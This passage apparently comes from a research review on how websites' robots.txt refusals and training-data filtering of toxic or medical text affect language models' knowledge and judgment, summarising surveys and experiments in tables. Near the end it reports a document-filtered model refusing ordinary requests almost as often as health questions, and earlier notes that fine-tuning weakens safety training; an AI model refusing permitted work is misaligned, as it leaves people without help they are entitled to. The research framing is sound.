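The entire difference comes from 715 sites whose servers refused requests for their robots.txt file. The first version counted these sites as blocking, which gave about 1,785 blocking sites out of 7,083. The correction excluded them, leaving about 1,070 out of the 6,368 sites with a readable file. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that receives this kind of refusal may treat the site as having no restrictions.

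The corrected figure accurately measures what site owners have written in robots.txt, but it probably understates how much crawlers are kept from collecting, because a server that blocks a program from reading robots.txt may well block it from reading the articles too. One site that began refusing that week was bmj.com, home of the *British Medical Journal*, the kind of journal where doctors write about medical errors.

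Other surveys differ mainly in which sites they sampled and what they counted. HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* (July 2026) covers popular sites plus an extra group of news publishers, which block AI crawlers about five times as often as the other sites. *AI preferences and opt-out signals* (undated) is a running count, limited to publishers, by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services, separates rules that name an AI crawler from wildcard rules that apply to every crawler.

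| Survey | Sample | What counts as blocking | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Million most visited sites | GPTBot shut out of the whole site | 10.6% |
| The same | Top thousand sites | The same | 25.2% |
| AnswerIndex, November 2026, corrected | 6,368 popular sites with a readable file | GPTBot shut out | 16.8% |
| The same, as first published | 7,083 sites, including 715 refusals | GPTBot shut out, or file refused | 25.2% |
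| HasData, July 2026 | 10,894 popular and news sites | Any AI crawler shut out | 15% |
| IPTC, undated | 504 publishers | GPTBot shut out | 38.1% |
| Zyte, 2026 | 11,100 landing pages | A rule against an AI crawler by name | 12.7% |
| The same | The same | A rule by name or by wildcard | 39.9% |

The figure of 25.2% appears twice by coincidence. Some of the remaining differences come from the use of different denominators. If AnswerIndex had divided by all 10,000 sites instead of only those with a readable file, its rate for GPTBot would have been about 11%.

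Zyte's higher figure, "nearly 4 in 10 sites", is harder to reconcile with the others. It includes the 27.2% of sites that block all crawlers with a wildcard rule. A wildcard rule that covers a whole site also blocks OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, unless the site makes an exception, yet only 6.7% of sites in the AnswerIndex census block OAI-SearchBot. Zyte may be counting wildcard rules that cover only part of a site, or its sample may be very different. Either way, Zyte's figure is a poor estimate of how much of the web refuses AI training.

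The census also found that more sites block crawlers that gather training text (14.3% to 17.8%, depending on the crawler) than crawlers that serve AI search or a user's request (at most 9.8% for any one crawler). Some sites therefore keep their text out of training but leave it available for retrieval.

### The shared opt-out and the law

Until late 2026, website owners who wanted to keep their sites out of AI training had to write a separate rule for each company's crawler. On 30 October, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a single rule, and an Anthropic engineer, Kevin Kelley, submitted the draft specification to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) quotes all four companies. Google said it wanted to spare owners from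 "managing separate instructions for every AI developer".

The site owner writes the label `__usage_ai-training` where a crawler's name would normally go, then lists the closed and open parts of the site as usual. The draft's example closes a whole site to training except for a folder of press materials. Under the draft, an owner who opens a folder this way expresses a preference for its use in training. A safety organisation could use the same format to offer its published lessons for training and keep everything else out.

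TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that the rule covers what companies do with a page but doesn't control whether their crawlers may fetch it. Sasson (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that existing wildcard rules don't count as a training preference. An owner with an old rule against all crawlers would have to add the new label to express that preference.

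Microsoft said it would start supporting the signal on 1 February 2027. Google's blog post gave only the year 2027, but a note later added to its crawler documentation, and recorded in its *Changelog*, says early 2027. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months". Kelley wrote that Anthropic had started building support, without giving a date. The signal therefore had no effect on training in 2026, and Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers will still depend on the companies to keep their word. The IETF's working group is also drafting a more general vocabulary for such preferences. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) had reached its eighth numbered draft by September.

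The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy text they can lawfully access in order to analyse it by computer, unless the rights holder has opted out. IPTC notes that the opt-out for online text must be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. Companies that sign the act's voluntary code of practice also commit to following robots.txt. A robots.txt rule can therefore carry legal weight in the EU. Rights holders cannot opt out of the directive's separate exception for scientific research organisations.

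In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator imposed a binding requirement on Google about opt-outs from AI features in search, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Google built a control that lets a site leave those features but has no effect on training, as PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains.

### The missing figure for safety organisations

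None of these surveys reports how often aviation or nuclear regulators, standards bodies, hospitals or security firms refuse AI crawlers. Those rates are needed to tell whether blocking has kept any professional safety writing out of training data.

The closest figures are in Zyte's breakdown by industry. It shows that 64% of newspaper sites disallow at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 3% of public utilities, transport companies and insurers, and 1% of facilities services. The sites are commercial and mostly lack large collections of incident reports, and the percentages leave out wildcard rules and server blocks. webhosting.today's *We audited the AI crawl posture of hosting companies* (2026) found that 8% of 573 hosting companies named any AI crawler in robots.txt. Hosting companies know how to write such a rule, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the low number.

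Newspapers have an obvious reason to refuse AI crawlers, because they sell their text. Regulators publish accident investigations so that people will read them, and they gain nothing by keeping them from models. Security firms publish accounts of attacks partly to attract customers. On motive alone, one would expect few regulators or security firms to refuse crawlers. Standards bodies are more like newspapers, since many sell their documents, but crawlers usually cannot get past the payment page anyway.

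Accidental bans may be a bigger problem for safety writing than deliberate ones. A hospital or small regulator may have an old wildcard rule, written to stop crawlers overloading its server, or use a web host that blocks AI crawlers by default. Surveys that count only rules naming an AI crawler would miss both.

Researchers could measure this with little effort by listing a few hundred safety organisations, fetching each one's robots.txt file, and requesting a sample of pages under the names of the main training crawlers. They would need to record separately the rules that name a crawler, the rules that apply to all crawlers, and refusals by the server. They would also need to weight each site by how much safety writing it holds, because one accident investigator's archive may contain more of it than a hundred hospital websites.

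Anyone studying these refusals would also have to check whether crawlers could find the documents. NASA's public database of aviation reports works through a search form, and crawlers generally follow links rather than fill in forms. NASA also publishes selected sets of reports as ordinary files, which a crawler can collect, but the rest of the database could be missing from a corpus even though no rule keeps crawlers out.

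## Models trained only on sites that permit crawling

To learn whether losing blocked websites makes a model worse, researchers have to train models with and without the blocked text and compare them, rather than just count the sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this with small models. The models trained without the blocked text were almost no worse on general knowledge and a little worse on medicine.

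### How to measure the loss

Fan and colleagues call the loss the data compliance gap. It is the difference in test scores between a model trained on the whole corpus and an otherwise identical "compliant" model trained only on pages that allow crawling. The gap depends on the test, the size of the models and how long they are trained.

The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Common Crawl, which collected the pages, had obeyed each site's robots.txt at the time of its visit, so the corpus still included pages from sites that later blocked crawlers. Fan and colleagues therefore applied the January 2025 robots.txt files to the whole corpus and removed the pages those files closed to AI crawlers. The compliant version had 8% fewer tokens. News, health and science sites lost the most pages, but the overall mix of topics barely changed.

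Researchers can measure the gap exactly by training both models from scratch, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to take one compliant model that has nearly finished training and complete its training twice, once with only compliant text and once with some blocked text mixed in. This only approximates the gap, because they add the blocked text late in training, but it lets them add back one subject at a time.

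All the models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In the from-scratch comparison, each model trained on 100 billion tokens, with other pages replacing the blocked ones in the compliant model's data. The experiment therefore measures the effect of losing particular pages, and offers little evidence about the effect of having less text overall.

### General knowledge

Across ten standard tests, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the compliant model averaged 42.8%. The compliant model's lead comes from one test, Winogrande, in which a model must pick which of two things a sentence refers to. The compliant model scored 57.5% on that test, and the model trained on everything scored 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the compliant model averaged 41.1%, against 41.4% for the model trained on everything. Both 0.3-point differences in the averages are probably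 noise.

Some of the tests could hardly have revealed a loss, because both models scored close to what guessing would give. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so guessing gives 20%, and both models scored about that. On MMLU, a four-option exam that includes medicine, law and computer security, guessing gives 25% and both scored 32%, so neither knew much about these professional subjects.

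Fan and colleagues also trained a third model without text from 1,158 news publishers, to test what would happen if every newspaper refused crawlers. This removed about another 4% of the tokens. The model averaged 42.6%. It also did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, where one would expect newspapers to help most.

Fan and colleagues did find losses on two kinds of factual question. The compliant model was worse at facts that appear in tables, lists or databases, and at spotting claims that someone had altered to mislead it. They suggest that the missing science and medical pages contained many tables, and that newspapers help a model reject false claims, but they didn't test either explanation separately. Both weaknesses could matter for safety advice, because many procedures are written as tables and checklists, and a ward manager may repeat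 a plausible but false belief about which bags are safe to store together. The test questions were about encyclopedic facts, however, so the results only give a reason to test whether safety advice is also affected.

### Medicine

For the late-training experiment, Fan and colleagues picked three groups from the 50 sites that had lost the most pages. The nine medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, the ten news sites about 1 billion, and the six maths and science sites about 1.4 billion. They added one group back at a time, in a short run of 100 billion tokens and a long one of 1.7 trillion.

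The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two tests. PubMedQA consists of questions about the findings of biomedical research papers, and in the other test, models judge claims about public health and science.

| Text in the final stretch | PubMedQA, short run | PubMedQA, long run | Health and science claims, short run | Health and science claims, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant only | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
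| With blocked news | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| With blocked medical text | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| With blocked maths and science | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

In the long run, the blocked medical text raised scores by 1.6 points on PubMedQA and 2.4 on the claims. The other two groups changed PubMedQA scores by only 0.2 points and claims scores by at most 1.1, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The medical gain is probably real, though small. It may be due more to the amount of text than to its subject, because the medical sites supplied ten times as much text as the news sites.

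It is unclear from these results whether longer training would widen or narrow the gap. The PubMedQA gain appeared only in the long training run, but Fan and colleagues report that the gap on the wider set of factual questions became less prominent with longer training.

The medical sites included WebMD and Healthline, which explain illnesses to the public, and the research publishers BioMed Central and JAMA Network. A model trained without them can lack facts about diseases and drugs. Neither test covered what a ward should do after a near miss, or how often a second check catches the wrong bag.

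### Whether copies can replace the original

Fan and colleagues think complying with crawling restrictions harms models so little because other sites republish the blocked text or report the same facts. Their evidence comes from a check that their filtering had worked, in which they searched both versions of the corpus for documents that shared a run of 50 words or tokens with pages from three blocked sites. Matches with the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354% of documents to 0.267%, and matches with Medical Xpress, a health news site, fell from 0.702% to 0.637%. One surviving passage was a Stanford press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, which Medical Xpress and an Australian health education site had both reprinted.

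This is good evidence that copies exist, but weaker evidence that they explain the null result. A match may be a single quoted paragraph from a long article, and nobody tested whether scores fell when the copies were removed too. The small models' poor grasp of the tested subjects could also account for much of the result.

The compliant model did miss some details. Fan and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 four-option questions from *New York Times* articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%, both barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Two far larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, scored about 90% without being shown the articles. They may have trained on the articles, learned the facts elsewhere or guessed from the wording, so their scores don't establish how well copies substitute for the originals.

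Republication probably works well for short safety alerts, such as the one about potassium chloride. Accident investigation reports are harder to replace, because newspapers report what caused a crash but few reprint the pages on how the maintenance crew checked its work and why the check failed.

A model that can't train on one newspaper's report of a factory fire can learn about the fire from another paper that permits crawling. Internal incident reports and playbooks, which were never on the open web, have no such substitute. When a nurse catches a wrong infusion bag, only the people on the ward know about it, and their report may be the only account.

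Copying is also selective, so a model can be trained on copies of most of the blocked text and still get a distorted picture. In the invented hospitals' public record of 40 accidents and 10 catches, suppose other sites have copied all the accident reports but only one of the catches. If the hospitals then block crawlers, a model can still be trained on 41 of the 50 cases. In those 41 cases the procedure appears to work only once, or about 2% of the time, compared with 20% in the full public record and a true rate of 95%.

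The same matching method could test this on real safety writing. Researchers could search a public corpus for a sample of public accident reports and a sample of near-miss reports, then compare the share of each that they find. They could also check whether safety organisations' sites are among those that refuse crawlers. The OSAI Index, a catalogue of how open AI models are, links to a published list of blocked English-language domains from the team behind Apertus, a family of Swiss models.

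### Larger models under the same rule

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise text more readily, so the gap may differ for them. More sites have refused crawlers since January 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the paired comparison with bigger models or newer bans. The closest evidence comes from Apertus, which was also trained only on sites that permit crawling, but it has no matching model trained with the blocked text included.

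ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team applied the January 2025 robots.txt files to web text going back to 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team then trained the models on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as Fan and colleagues used in their from-scratch comparison.

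The larger Apertus model scored 69.6% on MMLU after post-training. Llama 3.3, a Meta model of the same size, scored 87.5%, and OLMo 2, a fully open model less than half as large, scored 77.9%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, Apertus scored 30.6%, compared with 59.6% for Llama and 35.0% for OLMo.

The crawler bans can't be singled out as the cause of these differences. About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English. The team also removed the 5% of documents that looked most toxic, and changed the training method to stop the models memorising text word for word. Any of these choices, or differences in post-training, could lower a score on an English exam.

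CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new models follow the same rule and use no paywalled sources, yet before post-training they have mostly caught up with other open-source models on general language and factual knowledge. That fits the finding that compliance reduces general knowledge only slightly. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model still trails similar-sized models badly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. People at two organisations that have worked with Apertus told Swissinfo that restricting training data can lower a model's performance. Swissinfo adds that catching up will also take more computing power and investment.

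How much text a compliant model loses depends heavily on what counts as permission. The Apertus team uses a page unless its site has refused, so a small regulator or hospital that has never thought about AI crawlers counts as having agreed. For MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues estimate that this rule removes about 2% of the images. Keeping only images from sites in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96%.

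The new version may also have been trained on more safety writing than the old one, because the team added FinePDFs, a collection of text taken from PDF files, and accident investigators usually publish their reports as PDFs. The team adds specialist sources only if they improve test scores in the same field. That rule works for medicine and law, which have established tests. A collection of near-miss reports would be hard to add under this rule, because no standard test would measure what a model learned from it.

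### Specialist tests in medicine

The most detailed specialist results for Apertus are in medicine. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) further trained several open models on about 534,000 medical questions and answers. They compared the results with MedGemma, Google's medical model, and gave the same training to Gemma 3, the general model Google built MedGemma on. The five-test average in the table includes HealthBench, which grades free-form answers against criteria written by physicians. Longer answers tend to score better on HealthBench, so the last column adjusts for length.

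| Model | Average of five medical tests | HealthBench | HealthBench, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 48.4 | 39.4 | 35.7 |
| Apertus 70B with medical training | 54.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B with the same training | 58.7 | about 56 | about 46 |
| MedGemma 27B | 63.8 | 54.8 | 48.1 |

The extra training closed 40% of the gap between Apertus and MedGemma on the five tests. Apertus still scored lower than a Gemma model less than half its size that had received the same extra training. Gemma differs from Apertus in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of training only on sites that permit crawling.

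On HealthBench, the extra training mainly made the models' answers more complete. The theme with the largest gains, of 20 to 25 points, was emergency referrals, where the model has to recognise that someone needs urgent care. That skill is closer to risk judgment than anything Fan and colleagues tested. The gains also suggest that later training can repair much of a weakness in judgment, at least where the weakness lies in the model's habits.

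But the medically trained Apertus is no longer a clear example of a compliant model, because the answers it learned from were written by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose training data OpenAI has not released. Apertus may have learned material from blocked sites through those answers, which would be another form of republication. It could have learned from hospital files this way only if they had reached OpenAI.

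Part of the extra training came from 14,192 clinical guidelines, the documents in the mix that most resemble professional safety writing. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues left out the questions based on these guidelines, scores did not clearly change, but leaving out ordinary exam and patient questions lowered them. The models may already have learned the guidelines, or the tests may not have measured what guidelines teach.

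A test of safety judgment would also need experts who agree on the right answer. When clinicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, they agreed on which was safer at a level of only 0.306, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so little agreement, researchers would need very many cases to detect a gap of one or two points like the one Fan and colleagues found in medicine.

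## Models trained with toxic text removed

Developers often filter toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity, out of training data so that their models will produce less of it. In one experiment with small models, those trained on less of this text were worse at recognising it. In another, also with small models, it was harder to train such models to stop producing it. Incident reports record things going wrong, so a model trained on few of them might similarly be worse at spotting bad practice.

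### Taking toxic text out

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the training text at a time. To filter out toxic text, they used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic, and removed every document that scored above a threshold. They tried five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3, on both C4 and the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, including books, research papers and computer code.

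To test identification, they trained each model further on labelled examples, then had it separate toxic statements from harmless ones. A score of 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. To test generation, they had each model continue a prompt 25 times and recorded how often at least one continuation was toxic. The table shows some of the C4 results. ToxiGen and DynaHate are two of the identification test sets.

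| Text removed from C4 | Text left | Identification, ToxiGen | Identification, DynaHate round 4 | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92.2% | 91.4 | 85.7 | 49.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 41.8% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 82.8 | 34.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | 90.5 | 81.9 | 30.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 | 19.8% |

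The strictest filter more than halved the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text. It also lowered the model's performance at identifying toxic text by about 5% on average across four tests. Most of that loss came from two rounds of DynaHate, whose examples people wrote to fool a classifier. Even the unfiltered model performed worst on those rounds. Performance on ToxiGen, which also contains subtle and implied insults, hardly changed.

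Many of the smaller drops could be noise. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, and the sets differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test. But the average score for identifying toxic text fell with every stricter filter threshold on both C4 and the Pile, which is unlikely to be chance.

Losing text in general doesn't explain the result either. A different filter, which removed documents that didn't resemble Wikipedia or books, left only 45.6% of C4, yet toxicity identification improved by 1.8%. A model trained without the least toxic text also identified toxicity better than the unfiltered model. Every model was trained on the same labelled examples of toxicity before the test, so this later training did not make up for what was missing from pretraining.

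### Putting toxic text in

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to detoxify. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed 20 billion tokens of C4, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained each version twice.

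Probes are simple classifiers that use only a model's internal activity to predict whether the text it is processing is toxic. On average, they were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none. The difference is small, but the model trained with 4chan data also had more components on which probes were especially accurate, and some detoxification methods depend on those components.

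Li and colleagues think toxicity becomes easier to separate because of how models store features. A model has fewer internal dimensions than things to represent, so features have to share. If each feature i has a direction v_i of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Entanglement ranges from 0, when a feature has a direction to itself, to 1, when it shares a line with another feature. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, even the best arrangement leaves an overlap of √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Features with many examples had an entanglement of around 0.8. Features with few examples were more entangled, but their entanglement dropped sharply as Li and colleagues added more examples. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, it may share a direction with something common and harmless, so that suppressing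 toxicity also damages the harmless feature.

They then tried several ways to make the real models less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good answers. Preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request. Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes, to push that activity away from the toxic direction. The table gives average toxicity out of 100 on two sets of prompts.

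| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
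| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. The benefit of steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. At higher shares, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Preference training worked about equally well at 10% and 15% and less well at 20%. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

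Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ordinary writing more than the clean model's, so comparing the two at that strength makes the steering results look better than they are. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, because they did about equal damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The preference training result is more convincing because it holds on both sets of prompts with almost no extra damage.

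### Learning a category from contrast

Suppose a model has read hundreds of good follow-up plans for infusion bag mix-ups, all of which mention both separate storage and staff training. The plans don't show which measure prevents the next mix-up. If the model also reads about a ward that only retrained its staff and had the same accident a month later, it has a reason to put more weight on storage. The bad example helps because it differs from the good ones only in leaving out separate storage.

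Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found this pattern with multiple-choice questions. Training on correct answers alone did little to make a model less likely to accept plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers as well helped it identify them, and plausible wrong answers, which they call "near-misses" (unrelated to near-miss reports), had more influence than other wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training one model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning for other models to learn from. Li and colleagues' results also fit the pattern, since preference training, which shows the model good and bad answers together, gained far more from the 4chan text than fine-tuning on good answers alone.

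In these methods, someone has marked the wrong answers as wrong. Incident reports usually have such a label, since they describe what staff should have done, but 4chan posts don't. In the closest experiment to this, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After safety training, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

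The model trained on all the text complied with harmful requests 38.8% of the time, and the one trained on only the safest text complied 43.8% of the time. Adding moderately harmful text, rewritten to explain the harm, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals and then moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. This suggests that accounts of failure are more useful when they are explained. But another AI model wrote the explanations, and some of the gain may come from what that model had already learned about safe answers. Refusing a harmful request is also quite different from noticing a mistake in a hospital's plan, which the test did not measure.

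*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) likewise found that models trained only on safe text were the least safe before post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likens this finding to its own results on text about misbehaving AI.

### Results that point the other way

Removing unsafe images from the training data of image generators made their output safer without measurably reducing image quality. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on datasets in which between 0% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe. As that share increased, unsafe output rose steadily from 16.6% to 26.4% on prompts mostly designed to provoke it. Fine-tuning on attractive, entirely safe pictures made all the models less safe. The model with the cleanest training data was still the safest, although its safety declined most.

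This is consistent with Longpre and colleagues' conclusion that models produce less of what they have seen less of. It is weaker evidence against Li and colleagues, because the models were fine-tuned to produce better-looking pictures and nobody tried to steer them towards safety. Nobody tested whether the models could recognise an unsafe image either.

Friedrich and colleagues also found that the share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than the number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 26.2% of the model's output was unsafe when the collection held one million images and 20.6% when it held eight million. If safety writing works similarly, a fixed number of public reports will have less influence on a model's behavior as training corpora grow.

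*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) disagrees more directly. Its models trained without medical text could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model. Removing individual medical words even made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. The model did badly at this when whole documents had been removed, and refused many ordinary questions as well.

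According to the paper, a model can easily separate words it has seen in training from words it hasn't, but toxic sentences are harder to identify because they consist mostly of familiar words. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which were missing from their training data. A model trained on little text about infusion pumps may therefore identify a question as being about pumps but be unable to tell which of two pump procedures is dangerous.

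### How far this applies to incident reports

Toxicity is a style found on millions of pages, and a reader can often recognise it from the words alone. Bad practice, however, often looks fine. If an engineer at the invented retailer writes "restarted the server, all working now", the note sounds competent, and only someone who knows that a restart erases the evidence in memory will see the mistake. That specific fact may appear in only a few documents.

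Models seem to need a certain amount of text to represent facts cleanly, too. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, which pair a subject with an object, such as a country with its capital. A model was very likely to form a simple internal representation of a relation once the subjects and objects appeared together often enough in the training data. But in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that harmful text helps only with tendencies such as toxicity, because precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents and disappears when a developer removes them.

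The toxicity results are also hard to apply because of the amount of text involved. Li and colleagues' best mix contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts. The same ten per cent share of a corpus the size of Apertus's would be 1.5 trillion tokens, or a billion incident reports of 1,500 tokens each. Larger models may need a much smaller share, but these experiments can't show how small.

Some bad practice does resemble a style. In many fields, people recommend reminding staff to be careful, blame whoever was closest, and promise a review without setting a date. A model could learn to recognise these habits from public text if enough of it also reports whether the recommendations worked. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that any loss from missing reports would show up mainly in difficult cases. A test should therefore ask models to choose between a sound plan and a plausible but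 weak one, since almost any model would reject an obviously reckless plan.

The biggest difference between toxicity filtering and the invented hospitals' public record is which examples are missing. A toxicity filter removes the bad examples, whereas the hospitals published most of their accidents and hardly any of the mistakes they caught in time. A model trained on that record would have read plenty about failure but would lack the matching successes, such as a second ward that received the same wrong bag, where a nurse caught the mistake by comparing the labels.

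## Models trained with medicine or hazardous biology removed

Medical text is a better stand-in for safety writing than toxic text is, because it consists more of facts and procedures than of a style. Researchers have trained models without medical text, or without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, mainly to test whether this prevents misuse. Their experiments also show how leaving out most of the professional writing on a subject affects a model's knowledge and judgment.

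### Removing documents and removing words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, with and without its medical text. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because models this small have few dangerous abilities to measure. Their definition of medical text covered symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, devices and procedures, but not public health or healthcare policy. Filtering would therefore remove instructions for an infusion pump but probably keep a hospital's rules on reporting mix-ups.

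Document filtering was one of two methods used to remove medicine from the training data. A classifier judged each document as a whole and dropped the 18% it flagged as medical. Only about half the tokens in those documents were medical, so a lot of non-medical text was removed too. Many medical words also remained, because about 77% of all documents contained at least one.

In token filtering, the classifier judges each word or piece of a word in context, so it can filter out a passing mention of salmonella in an article about growing vegetables and keep the rest. In one version, called masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never sees them.

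Document filtering is much closer than token filtering to a website refusing crawlers. If a hospital blocks crawlers from its site, whole pages disappear from the training data, including harmless parts, but other sites still mention the same drugs and machines. Token filtering is roughly like deleting a word from everyone else's pages, which no site owner can do. Document filtering still removes far more than one site's refusal would, because it drops medical pages from every site, including any copies.

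### What the models no longer knew

Rathi and Radford measured the loss by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the computing to match the document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth to match the model trained with token removal. Both fractions shrank as the models grew.

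The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores did not drop noticeably in the humanities or in sciences far from medicine, but token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. These results cover only the largest models, because the smaller ones scored too low for a useful comparison even without filtering.

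This loss is far larger than the one or two points that Fan and colleagues found when nine blocked medical sites were missing from the training data. In that experiment, models could still learn medicine from the rest of the web. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differed, but it suggests that the loss depends heavily on how much other writing covers the same subject.

The models also answered health questions that people often type into search engines, and another AI model graded the answers. Models trained with token filtering were correct ten to twenty times less often than the unfiltered model, a larger drop than document filtering caused.

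In one published sample, the models were asked how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model correctly named food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*. The model trained with masking attributed botulism to bullying and social media. The document-filtered model identified it as a food-borne illness, but attributed it to salmonella and fungal toxins and advised people to avoid undercooked meat and eggs. Botulism from food usually comes from badly preserved food, so somebody could follow this advice and still eat contaminated food.

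These are single answers from small models, and some of the document-filtered model's other answers were much worse. One answer, to a question about how to tell a cold from Covid, was that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F.

### Recognising medicine, and telling illnesses apart

Probes on the filtered models' internal activity could still distinguish medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford found that this worked less well for small models trained with token filtering, but the gap closed as model size increased.

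In a harder version of the task, probes had to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered models. All three kinds of model were about equally good at telling either subject from non-medical text.

So token filtering preserved the coarse distinction but weakened the finer one. This result doesn't apply directly to withheld incident reports, because document filtering is the better comparison for those. Document filtering did less harm on this test, perhaps because medical words still appeared on the remaining pages. The models in the harder test also had only 61 million parameters, and nobody has checked whether the finer distinction recovers in larger models as the coarse one did.

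Refusal training gave the opposite ranking. Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to decline health questions with a one-sentence reply and to answer ordinary requests as usual, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal declined about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without declining notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with masking declined slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

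Part of that failure depended on how the model had to refuse. When the document-filtered model could refuse with a single special marker instead of a sentence, it refused few ordinary requests, though it still lagged slightly on health questions. Training a model to be cautious about a subject it knows poorly may therefore make it cautious about everything, depending on how the training is done.

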